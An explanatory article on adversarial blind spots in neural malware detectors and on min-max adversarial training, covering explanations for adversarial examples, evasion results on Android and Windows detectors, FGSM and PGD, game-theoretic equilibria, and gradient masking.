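# Adversarial blind spots in neural malware detectors and min-max robust training

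## What is a blind spot in a malware detector, and why does ordinary training leave one?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking a victim's files for ransom. A malware detector is a classifier that labels a program malicious or benign, ideally before anyone runs it. Detectors long relied on rules that analysts wrote by hand. Over the past decade or so, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks for the task on large collections of labeled files.

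Neural malware detectors score well on ordinary files but can fail almost completely on files that someone has altered to mislead them. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been altered, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most early work on adversarial examples concerned images. The problem is more practical in malware detection, because people who write malware want the classifier to fail. One response is adversarial training, which generates altered inputs against the current model and trains on them. Its best-known form is a min-max problem, in which one search looks for the altered input that the detector handles worst and a second adjusts the detector to handle it. How much adversarial training can help depends on why ordinary training fails.

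### From a program to a label

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a program must first be converted into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Windows programs request services from the operating system, such as opening a file, through named functions known as API calls. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, counted 22,761 distinct calls in their collection of Windows programs and gave each program a vector with one entry per call, 1 if the call is present in the file and 0 if it is absent. Android permissions, which an app has to declare before it can use the camera or the network, can be encoded the same way. Other detectors instead take the raw bytes of the file in order, each a number from 0 to 255.

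API calls and permissions are static features, meaning software can extract them without running the program. The feature vector records only that a call is present, not what the program does with it, so two very different programs with the same vector always receive the same label.

The network passes the vector through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The detector of Al-Dujaili and colleagues had three such layers of 300 units each, followed by two outputs, one for benign and one for malicious. A final step converts the outputs into probabilities, and the larger probability determines the label. The weights and constants are the parameters, usually written θ. The decision boundary is the surface in feature space where the two probabilities are equal.

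### Loss, gradient and error rates

Suppose a toy detector with three features and no hidden layers computes a score s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃ and converts it into a probability that the program is malicious, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A malicious program with features (1, 1, 0) has s = 3 and p ≈ 0.95.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true label y. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the true label, which gives a loss of about 0.05 here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the three features lists how fast the loss changes as each feature changes. It is roughly (−0.09, −0.05, +0.19), so increasing x₃ raises the loss fastest. Switching x₃ from 0 to 1 lowers the score to −1 and the probability of malice to 0.27. The predicted label becomes benign and the loss rises to 1.31. This increase is far larger than 0.19 because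 a gradient describes only very small changes, and a feature that is either present or absent cannot change by a small amount.

Training uses the other gradient, the one with respect to θ, to adjust the weights step by step so that the loss falls. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises E[L(θ, x, y)], the expected loss over files drawn from some distribution. In practice, it minimises the average loss over the training files. This average can be low even when the loss on a few files is high. If 999 files have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average is about 0.015. A file that is missing from the training set doesn't affect the average.

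A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious files it fails to flag. On a test set of 3,800 benign and 3,800 malicious files, Al-Dujaili and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had a false positive rate of 8.2% and a false negative rate of 8.1%, or about 310 mistakes of each kind.

The evasion rate is the share of attacked malware that the detector labels benign, and papers calculate it in two ways. Suppose a detector catches 92 of 100 malicious files, and 60 of those 92 pass as benign after an attacker alters them. If the eight original misses still pass, the evasion rate is 68% of all the malware, or 65% of the malware the detector originally caught. A detector with a low false negative rate can still have a high evasion rate. White-box attacks, which can use the detector's parameters and gradients, evaded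 the same 2018 network 99.7% of the time.

### Where the phrase comes from

Al-Dujaili and colleagues define blind spots as regions, on either side of the decision boundary, where the boundary is inaccurate because training provided no examples there. A blind spot can therefore make a detector miss malware or flag harmless software, although malware authors have little use for the second kind of error.

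This definition attributes blind spots to a lack of training examples, but that cannot be the full explanation. The network trained on 22,800 files, while the number of possible vectors with 22,761 binary entries has 6,852 digits. Almost all of feature space therefore contains no training examples, including most places where ordinary test files fall, yet the detector labelled about 92% of those test files correctly. Some other factor must determine whether the network generalises well in an empty region.

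Researchers used the term "blind spot" for image classifiers before they applied it to malware detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They succeeded for every image they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see, and concluded that the networks have "intrinsic blind spots" whose structure is connected to the data "in a non-obvious way". They described these as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to about zero.

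### Three explanations

The simplest explanation, following the 2018 definition literally, is that the boundary is wrong where no training data fixed it. If so, training on examples from those empty regions would repair the fault, and two networks trained on different data should have different blind spots because their gaps differ. But Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images. Changes computed against one digit-recognition network caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller one, while larger random noise caused no errors. They found somewhat more support for the prediction about repair. Continually mixing fresh adversarial examples into training brought a small network's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a conventional method of regularisation. That test used unaltered digits, so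 the result shows better generalisation but is little evidence of resistance to attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes blind spots to linearity. If a model computes a weighted sum w·x over n features, an attacker who shifts each feature by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change grows with n even though the change to each feature stays at ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the sum shifts by 0.01 in a model with 100 features and by 1 in a model with 10,000. Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

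If this account is right, one easily computed step along the sign of the gradient should be enough to fool a network, and plain linear models should be just as vulnerable. Both predictions hold on MNIST, where the single step gave a 99.9% error rate on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. Random noise should also do little, because its effects on the output mostly cancel out.

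Later evidence contradicts the literal version of the claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a line between two inputs. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, and the output changed slope more often in that direction than in a random one. The argument about many dimensions may still hold roughly, but it needs adapting for malware because a feature that is 0 or 1 cannot change by 0.01. Having many features makes a malware detector more vulnerable mainly because the attacker has more possible changes from which to pick a few influential ones.

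Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network has often learned a pattern that does predict the label. They treat a feature as any function f of the input and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each input, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some positive γ. Features that meet only the first condition are predictive but fragile. Average-loss training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether fragile or robust.

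Suppose benign apps declare some harmless permission far more often than malicious apps do. The permission is then evidence that an app is benign, and a detector that ignored it would be less accurate on ordinary files. But any malware author can declare the same permission in a malicious app.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as another class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set when the wrong class was random, and 43.7% when the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so that the robust features consistently indicated the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The fragile patterns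 evidently carry information that generalises. Because these patterns are in the data, two networks trained separately are likely to learn the same ones, which explains the shared blind spots that are a problem for the first account.

The evidence comes from images, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns of this kind should be called useful features, since a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on that concession by distinguishing examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots specific to one set of weights. Both kinds can presumably occur in the same detector.

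Only the missing-example account implies that more data from the neglected region would help whatever its source. On the linear account, the result depends on which examples are added. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on adversarial examples continually regenerated against the current network, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. If fragile features cause the blind spot, more ordinary files would only confirm that those features are predictive. Adversarial examples would still help by penalizing reliance on those features, but they may reduce accuracy on ordinary files.

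### The first test on Android malware

In 2016 it was still unclear whether this carried over from images to malware, where features are binary and an altered program still has to work. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues ran an early test in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They knew of no mature public neural detector, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. They represented each app as a vector of 545,333 binary features. Any one app has very few of these features, and the average malicious app had 62.

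The simulated attacker could add at most 20 features and could not remove any. Each added feature had to be an entry in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The attacker used the network's gradient to choose which entries to add.

Their reference network, with two layers of 200 units, reached 98.35% accuracy when malware made up 30% of each training batch, only slightly above the 95.7% that a detector would score by calling every app in DREBIN benign. The network missed 9.73% of malware and flagged 1.29% of benign apps. The attack made it miss 63% of the malware it had previously caught, using between 14 and 15 added features on average. Across all the architectures they attacked, the misclassification rate ranged from 35% to 84%, with no clear link between a network's shape and its resistance. The conference version, *Adversarial Examples for Malware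 Detection* (2017), gives 63% as its headline figure.

Later work showed how much such a figure depends on the set-up. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, applied the same method to a DREBIN detector restricted to 500 selected features and evaded it only 33% of the time. On a small set of 398 apps described by their permissions, the method always succeeded. Adding features at random raised the evasion rate on the DREBIN detector only from 5.6%, the rate for unaltered malware, to 6.0%. This is consistent with the earlier description of blind spots as pockets that random changes rarely reach.

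Grosse and colleagues also tried to make their networks harder to fool. Using fewer features mostly had the opposite effect, and a detector limited to manifest features was fooled up to 99% of the time. Distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, lowered the attack's success rate to about 40% but let more ordinary malware through.

Retraining on adversarial examples, the remedy that all three explanations support to some degree, helped very little. The networks trained for one more epoch on a batch that mixed benign apps with 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. For the network with 30% malware per batch, 100 samples lowered the misclassification rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 samples raised it to 79%. With 50% malware per batch, the best result was a fall from 69% to 68%. The six-point improvement is itself doubtful, because the paper's table of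 attack results lists the 30% network at 63% before retraining, which would make 67% an increase.

It was a weak trial of the idea because it used only one round of examples, made against a network that then changed. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended generating new examples for each newly trained network. They also thought it promising to build the attack into the loss function, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done for images.

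## How does robustness become a min-max problem, and what would a solution guarantee?

Ordinary training minimises E[L(θ, x, y)], which counts each file only as it stands. A detector that faces an attacker has to cope with every version of the file that the attacker could submit. Robust training therefore replaces the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in a set of permitted versions:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

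The perturbation set S(x) contains every version of x that the designer assumes an attacker can produce, including x itself. The attacker picks the version x′ with the highest loss. The label y stays the same because altered malware is still malware. E averages these worst-case losses over the data distribution, and the outer minimisation selects the parameters θ that make the average lowest. Nobody has much reason to disguise a benign file as malware, so the designer can let S(x) contain only x for benign files, which makes the maximum equal to the ordinary loss on x.

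The earlier toy detector had a loss of 0.05 on the malicious program (1, 1, 0). Suppose the attacker's only possible change is to switch on the third feature. S(x) then has two members, with losses of 0.05 and 1.31. Ordinary training uses the original program's loss of 0.05, while robust training uses the larger loss, 1.31.

Because the minimization over θ is outside the maximization over x′, the designer fixes θ first. The attacker, who can see θ, then picks the worst x′ for each file separately. This is a white-box attacker with unlimited computing time. A real attacker who has to guess θ cannot cause a higher loss within S(x), so the worst-case loss is an upper bound for weaker attackers too.

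### Attack and defence as two halves of one problem

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the inner maximisation attacks a given network, while the outer minimisation trains a robust one. Earlier methods can then be seen as more or less accurate ways of solving one of these two problems. The single gradient-sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues is a crude inner maximisation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is a better one that takes many small steps. Training on single-step examples amounts to solving the whole min-max problem as if the loss were linear around each input.

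Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted the formula to malware by defining S(x) as the set of binary vectors that preserve the program's malicious function. In practice, they let the attacker add features but never remove them.

### From statistical decisions to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in the 1930s and 1940s that a statistician should choose the decision rule with the smallest maximum risk. Wald was guarding against uncertainty about the true state of the world, not against an adversary. Robust optimisation, which became a separate field in the 1970s, applied the same idea to planning and engineering problems with imprecise data. Its practitioners assume that each uncertain quantity lies in an "uncertainty set" and look for the solution with the best worst-case performance over that set.

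Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) applied this theory to neural networks in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. They also recalled that robust optimisation is closely related to regularisation, which penalises large coefficients during fitting. Suppose a least-squares fit chooses coefficients v to minimise the error ‖Av − b‖, but the data matrix A may be off by any matrix of size up to γ. The worst such matrix adds exactly γ‖v‖ to the error, so guarding against it is the same as fitting the given data with a penalty of γ‖v‖.

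Their objective for networks is the min-max formula with a sum over training examples in place of the expectation. They considered the exact inner maximum intractable in general, so they approximated it with one step on each input that raises the loss, followed by one step on θ that lowers it. The network trains only on altered examples. Each update needs two passes through the network instead of one, so they expected training to take twice as long.

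Huang, Xu and colleagues published almost the same objective in the same month in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), and solved the inner maximisation by treating the network as linear near each input. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits them with the first min-max definition, but Huang and colleagues noted that Goodfellow and colleagues had already discussed such a definition, mainly for its regularising effect on logistic regression.

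The formula was thus two years old when Mądry and colleagues took it up, and they mostly contributed evidence that it could work. They used many-step attacks in training and found that repeated searches from random starting points reached similar losses, which suggested that the inner problem was easier than was assumed in the 2015 papers. They also tested against a wider range of attacks. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move by 0.7. Their attack must have been weak, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can recognise.

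On MNIST, the single-step attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The robustly trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the robust network kept only 45.8% under attack. It was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network.

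### A case with an exact answer

Huang and colleagues noted that the inner maximum has an exact formula for a linear model with logistic loss when each feature can move by at most ε. The label y is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the detector is right, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker wants the smallest margin.

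Each feature contributes to the margin separately, so the worst move is the one already described for linear models, a shift of ε in every feature against the detector. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)))

Suppose a linear detector has weights w = (2, −1) and no bias, and receives a malicious input x = (1, 0.5), so that y = +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20. With ε = 0.6, the attacker lowers the first feature to 0.4 and raises the second to 1.1. The margin falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to −0.3, so the detector labels the input benign and the loss rises to about 0.85.

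A second detector has weights (1.5, 0). Its margin on the same input is also 1.5 and its ordinary loss is also 0.20, so ordinary training on this input does not favor either detector. But its absolute weights sum to 1.5 instead of 3, so its worst-case margin is 0.6 and its worst-case loss is about 0.44. Min-max training therefore favors the second detector, which ignores a feature that the attacker could use to make malware look benign. If that feature helps to classify other files, ignoring it will reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat.

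As in the least-squares case, robustness here penalises large weights. But the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it has little effect for an input whose margin is much larger than the penalty.

This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because the direction that raises the loss fastest can change from one point of S(x) to the next. The move that looks best at x may not lead to the maximum, so the inner problem needs a search.

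### What a low worst-case loss rules out

With two labels, a detector can be wrong only if it gives the true label a probability of ½ or less, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the maximum loss over S(x) is below ln 2, the detector is right on every member of S(x). In the linear example, the weights (1.5, 0) pass this test at ε = 0.6 and the weights (2, −1) fail it. A pass covers every permitted shift, including those from attacks not yet invented.

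This guarantee holds only for the true maximum. If the highest loss a search finds is 0.4, the true maximum is at least 0.4, and a better search could find a higher loss.

The training objective takes the maximum loss within S(x) but still averages across files. A low average therefore does not protect every file, and training can still neglect a rare one. Suppose the average worst-case loss is r. Losses are never negative, so at most a share r/0.69 of files can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more, the level needed for an error. An average of 0.1 leaves room for errors on up to 14% of files. If half the files are malicious, all of those errors could fall on malware, and the evasion rate could be as high as 29%. Mądry and colleagues describe a model with "(nearly) vanishing" risk as perfectly robust, which overstates the guarantee when the risk is small but not zero.

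Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem may have a high loss, because it is only the best θ the chosen network allows. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that classified well after ordinary training could end up giving every image the same label when trained against PGD. Larger networks reached lower worst-case losses. A robust boundary has to keep the whole neighbourhood of each point on the correct side, so it can be much more complicated than one that only separates the points themselves.

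Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss used in adversarial training. A defender wants few errors, but an error count gives no useful gradient, so both halves of the min-max problem use a smooth substitute such as the logarithmic loss. They argue that this substitution voids all guarantees of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a multi-class example. With ten classes, one altered input might leave the true class at a probability of 0.11, with every other class at 0.10 or 0.09. Another could give the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second is an error, but its loss is 0.71 against 2.21 for the first, so an attacker who maximises the loss picks the first input, which the model still classifies correctly.

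A malware detector with two labels does not have this problem, because its loss crosses 0.69 exactly where its decision flips. If it misclassifies any member of S(x), it misclassifies the one with the highest loss. Even with ten classes, a true maximum below 0.69 still rules out errors, so "all guarantees" seems too strong. The objection is stronger against the outer step, since the θ with the lowest average worst-case loss may not leave the fewest files open to attack.

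The guarantee does not cover inputs outside S(x). The linear detector with weights (2, −1) withstands any shift of less than 0.5 per feature on the example input and fails just above that. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained for shifts of up to 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after that limit. For malware, the guarantee therefore depends on how completely the designer has listed the changes an attacker can make to a file.

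A low worst-case loss on the training files also does not establish a low one on new files. Robey and colleagues list "robust overfitting", in which robustness on test data gets worse as training continues, among the known faults of adversarial training. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) connects the training average to the expectation in the formula with bounds on the generalisation error and on the number of examples that adversarial training needs. Such bounds normally assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which may not be true of new malware.

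### Whether the order of moves matters

In the min-max problem, the attacker responds to a known detector. In the max-min problem, the attacker first commits to a way of altering the data, and the designer then picks the best θ for it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value cannot exceed the min-max value.

In the strict sense, a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of one detector and one attack where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. It can exist only if the min-max and max-min values are equal, though many papers call the min-max formula a "saddle-point problem" without checking this. The guarantee requires only a low worst-case loss at one θ, so it doesn't need an equilibrium. Without one, however, the attacker can always switch to a better attack when the detector is the best response to the current one.

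*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two values can differ, using points on a line. Half the inputs belong to class A and sit at 0. The rest belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The designer has only two classifiers. One assigns class B to everything below −½, and the other assigns it to everything above ½.

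The attacker can make any classifier the designer picks wrong on every point by moving the B points to 0 and the A points to the side where that classifier predicts B. The min-max value is therefore an error rate of 1. If the attacker must commit first and moves all the A points to 1, the designer picks the classifier that predicts B on the left, which gets every A point right. The max-min value is ½.

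If the designer tosses a coin for each input to choose a classifier, the attacker still wins on every B point but can only guess the correct side for each A point, so the error rate falls to ¾. An attacker who moves first can also toss a coin for each A point, which raises the max-min value to ¾. The two values are now equal, and neither player gains by changing their odds. The example depends on the restriction to two classifiers, since a classifier that always answered A would be wrong only half the time.

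Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, allowed a much wider choice of classifiers and proved that if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, no equilibrium exists. The penalty can depend on how many points the attacker moves or how far. Such an attacker alters only points close enough to the decision boundary for the change to flip their label. The designer's best reply is to relabel the strip they came from, after which the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack, and that an attack designed to work on unknown classifiers is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier.

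This proof depends on the attacker's penalty. Pinot and colleagues describe an equilibrium without it for two bell-shaped classes, in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, including points that cannot cross it. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither side has a reason to change strategy. They dismiss this case as pathological, but *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that equilibria without randomisation exist much more generally when the attacker faces no penalty and the designer can draw any boundary. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) likewise concludes that neither side gains by moving first in that setting.

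These positive results are unlikely to carry over to malware detectors. A network of fixed size cannot represent every decision boundary. The existence proof also applies to spaces in which any two points have a midpoint, such as ordinary continuous space, but two binary vectors that differ in a single feature have no other binary vector between them.

Meunier and colleagues proved more generally that the min-max and max-min values are equal when the designer can choose a probability distribution over classifiers and the attacker can move each input at random. The loss must be bounded and meet a mild continuity condition. There are then pairs of strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium, and an exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the designer mixes a finite number of classifiers. The values are equal without randomised classifiers if the loss is convex in θ and the set of permitted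 θ is convex, as with the linear logistic detector, but neural networks don't meet that condition. Randomising mainly benefits the designer, because an attacker who knows the classifiers' parameters and probabilities never needs to randomise.

The measured benefit of mixing networks varies. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network, used 80% of the time, with a second network trained on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under an adapted PGD attack rose from 42% to 55%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and gained little more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and about twelve times as long with four. The experiments used different training procedures and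 attacks, so the size of the gain is unclear.

A randomised detector is also awkward to use, since it may flag a file on one scan and pass it on the next. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) avoids this by fixing a number of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote among them. The resulting deterministic classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomised one, and the number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options open to the attacker.

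Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) studies a simple linear game whose equilibria all select the same robust classifier. If the attacker and the designer take turns making their best reply to each other, as in adversarial training, they may never converge to that classifier.

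## How is the worst-case input found when features can vary continuously?

Researchers first developed methods for finding the inner maximum on images, where each pixel can change by any small amount, and later adapted them to binary malware features. The usual perturbation set for images, S(x), lets every feature change by at most ε in either direction, so it is a box centred on x.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

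Close to x, a smooth loss behaves almost like a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at x, a small change δ gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

As with the linear detector, each feature contributes separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, so setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) for every feature exactly maximises the linearised loss, increasing it by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation.

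For a linear detector with logistic loss, FGSM finds the true maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

In a neural network, the slope of the loss at x may not predict how the loss changes elsewhere in the box. Suppose a detector has one feature and ε is 0.6. As the feature increases, the loss rises by 1 per unit up to a shift of 0.3, then falls by 2 per unit. As the feature decreases, the loss falls by 1 per unit down to a shift of −0.2, then rises by 2 per unit to the edge of the box. The gradient at x is positive, so FGSM shifts the feature by +0.6, where the loss is 0.3 lower than at x. The maximum is at −0.6, where the loss is 0.6 higher than at x.

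### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD replaces the single jump with a series of short ones. The search starts at a random point in the box. It computes the gradient there, moves every feature by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and brings any feature that has left the box back to the nearest permitted value. It then repeats this from the new point:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

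Π is the projection onto S(x). When S(x) is a box, Π clips feature i to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. An attacker can run the search from several random starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

In the one-feature example, PGD from the original input with steps of 0.1 moves to +0.3 and then oscillates around it, for a gain of 0.3. From any start below −0.2, it moves to the true maximum at −0.6, where clipping stops it. A third of the box lies below −0.2, so one random start reaches the true maximum with probability 1/3, and at least one of ten does with probability 98%.

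Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with 40 steps of size 0.01 for ε = 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2 for ε = 8. They used only one starting point per image because the next pass through the data would draw a new one. Seven-step training requires seven gradients for the search and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

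### Evidence that the search works

PGD can stop at any local peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each image until the loss levelled off. On both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for a given image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

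The searches found different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss dipped on the straight line between two of them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, as in the one-feature example, so FGSM could not have found them. An attacker apparently has many options of similar quality, so it makes little difference which one a search finds.

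Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients with respect to the input, will find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compare this restriction on the attacker to cryptography, which also assumes limited computing power.

Higher peaks may still exist. PGD finds a peak only if it starts in the region from which its steps lead there. If that region fills a millionth of the box, 100,000 random starts have about a 90% chance of missing it, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the region could be far smaller. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher peaks are possible and claim only that first-order methods rarely find them. Ten images are also a small sample. Training with PGD therefore does not provide the min-max formula's guarantee.

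### Results on digits and photographs

The accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in 2017 depended on how thoroughly the attacker searched:

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (of 255) | None | 87.3% |
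| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Extra steps and starts kept finding errors even though the final losses were similar, because a small difference in loss is enough to flip the label of an image near the decision boundary. Attackers without access to the network did worse. When they computed PGD examples on a separately trained copy, the network still classified 95.7% of the MNIST images and 64.2% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

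The structure of the MNIST network helps explain the gap between the two datasets. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each did little more than set pixels below some threshold to zero, so small changes to pixels well below the threshold had no effect. MNIST images consist almost entirely of ink or blank paper, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, so thresholding discards little information. It would presumably discard much more from a photograph. Thresholding was also not enough without adversarial training, since PGD fooled networks on every test image when Mądry and colleagues built such features into them by hand.

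With PGD training, making the CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on unaltered images and from 43.7% to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Width did little against this attack without adversarial training, since the wide network was only 3.5% accurate after ordinary training.

At ε = 8, the wide network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images from seven-step PGD. It also did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, where its accuracy was 90.3%. Researchers call this "label leaking", because the network can pick up clues to the label from the alteration itself. FGSM produces such a restricted set of alterations that a network can fit them without becoming robust elsewhere in the box. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples, and FGSM training is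 then reasonable. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network with the same single step, so a longer search might have found an error rate much higher than their 17.9%.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search is poor, and measured accuracy doesn't show which. A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients give an attacker no useful direction for finding them.

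This can easily happen with the toy detector, whose score is s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃. It gives the program (1, 1, 0) a score of 3. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged, but the score becomes 30 and the probability of malice differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. A computer that keeps about seven significant digits rounds the probability to exactly 1 and calculates a gradient of zero. PGD then never moves from this point, which makes the detector look more robust than it is.

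In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented as resistant to white-box attacks at that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients. Some included steps with no usable derivative, some altered the input at random, and some ran so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation when computing gradients, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the problem in different variables. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

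The other two defences used adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, close to the original claim. The second defence combined single-step training with examples computed in advance on another network, and kept only 15% accuracy at about half the ε.

The paper also lists warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or an attack fails even when ε is very large. The absence of these signs does not prove that the search was good.

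### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also develop during training. PGD takes a lot of compute, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that starting each step from a random point in the box helps. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Training with a full step from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy under this attack, while training from a random start gave 44.01% after 12 minutes. Raising the step size from 8 to 10 increased accuracy to 46.06%, but a step size of 16 reduced it to 0.00%.

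In Wong and colleagues' own results, the method did less well than seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups, which reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes. They still describe the method as being as effective as PGD training.

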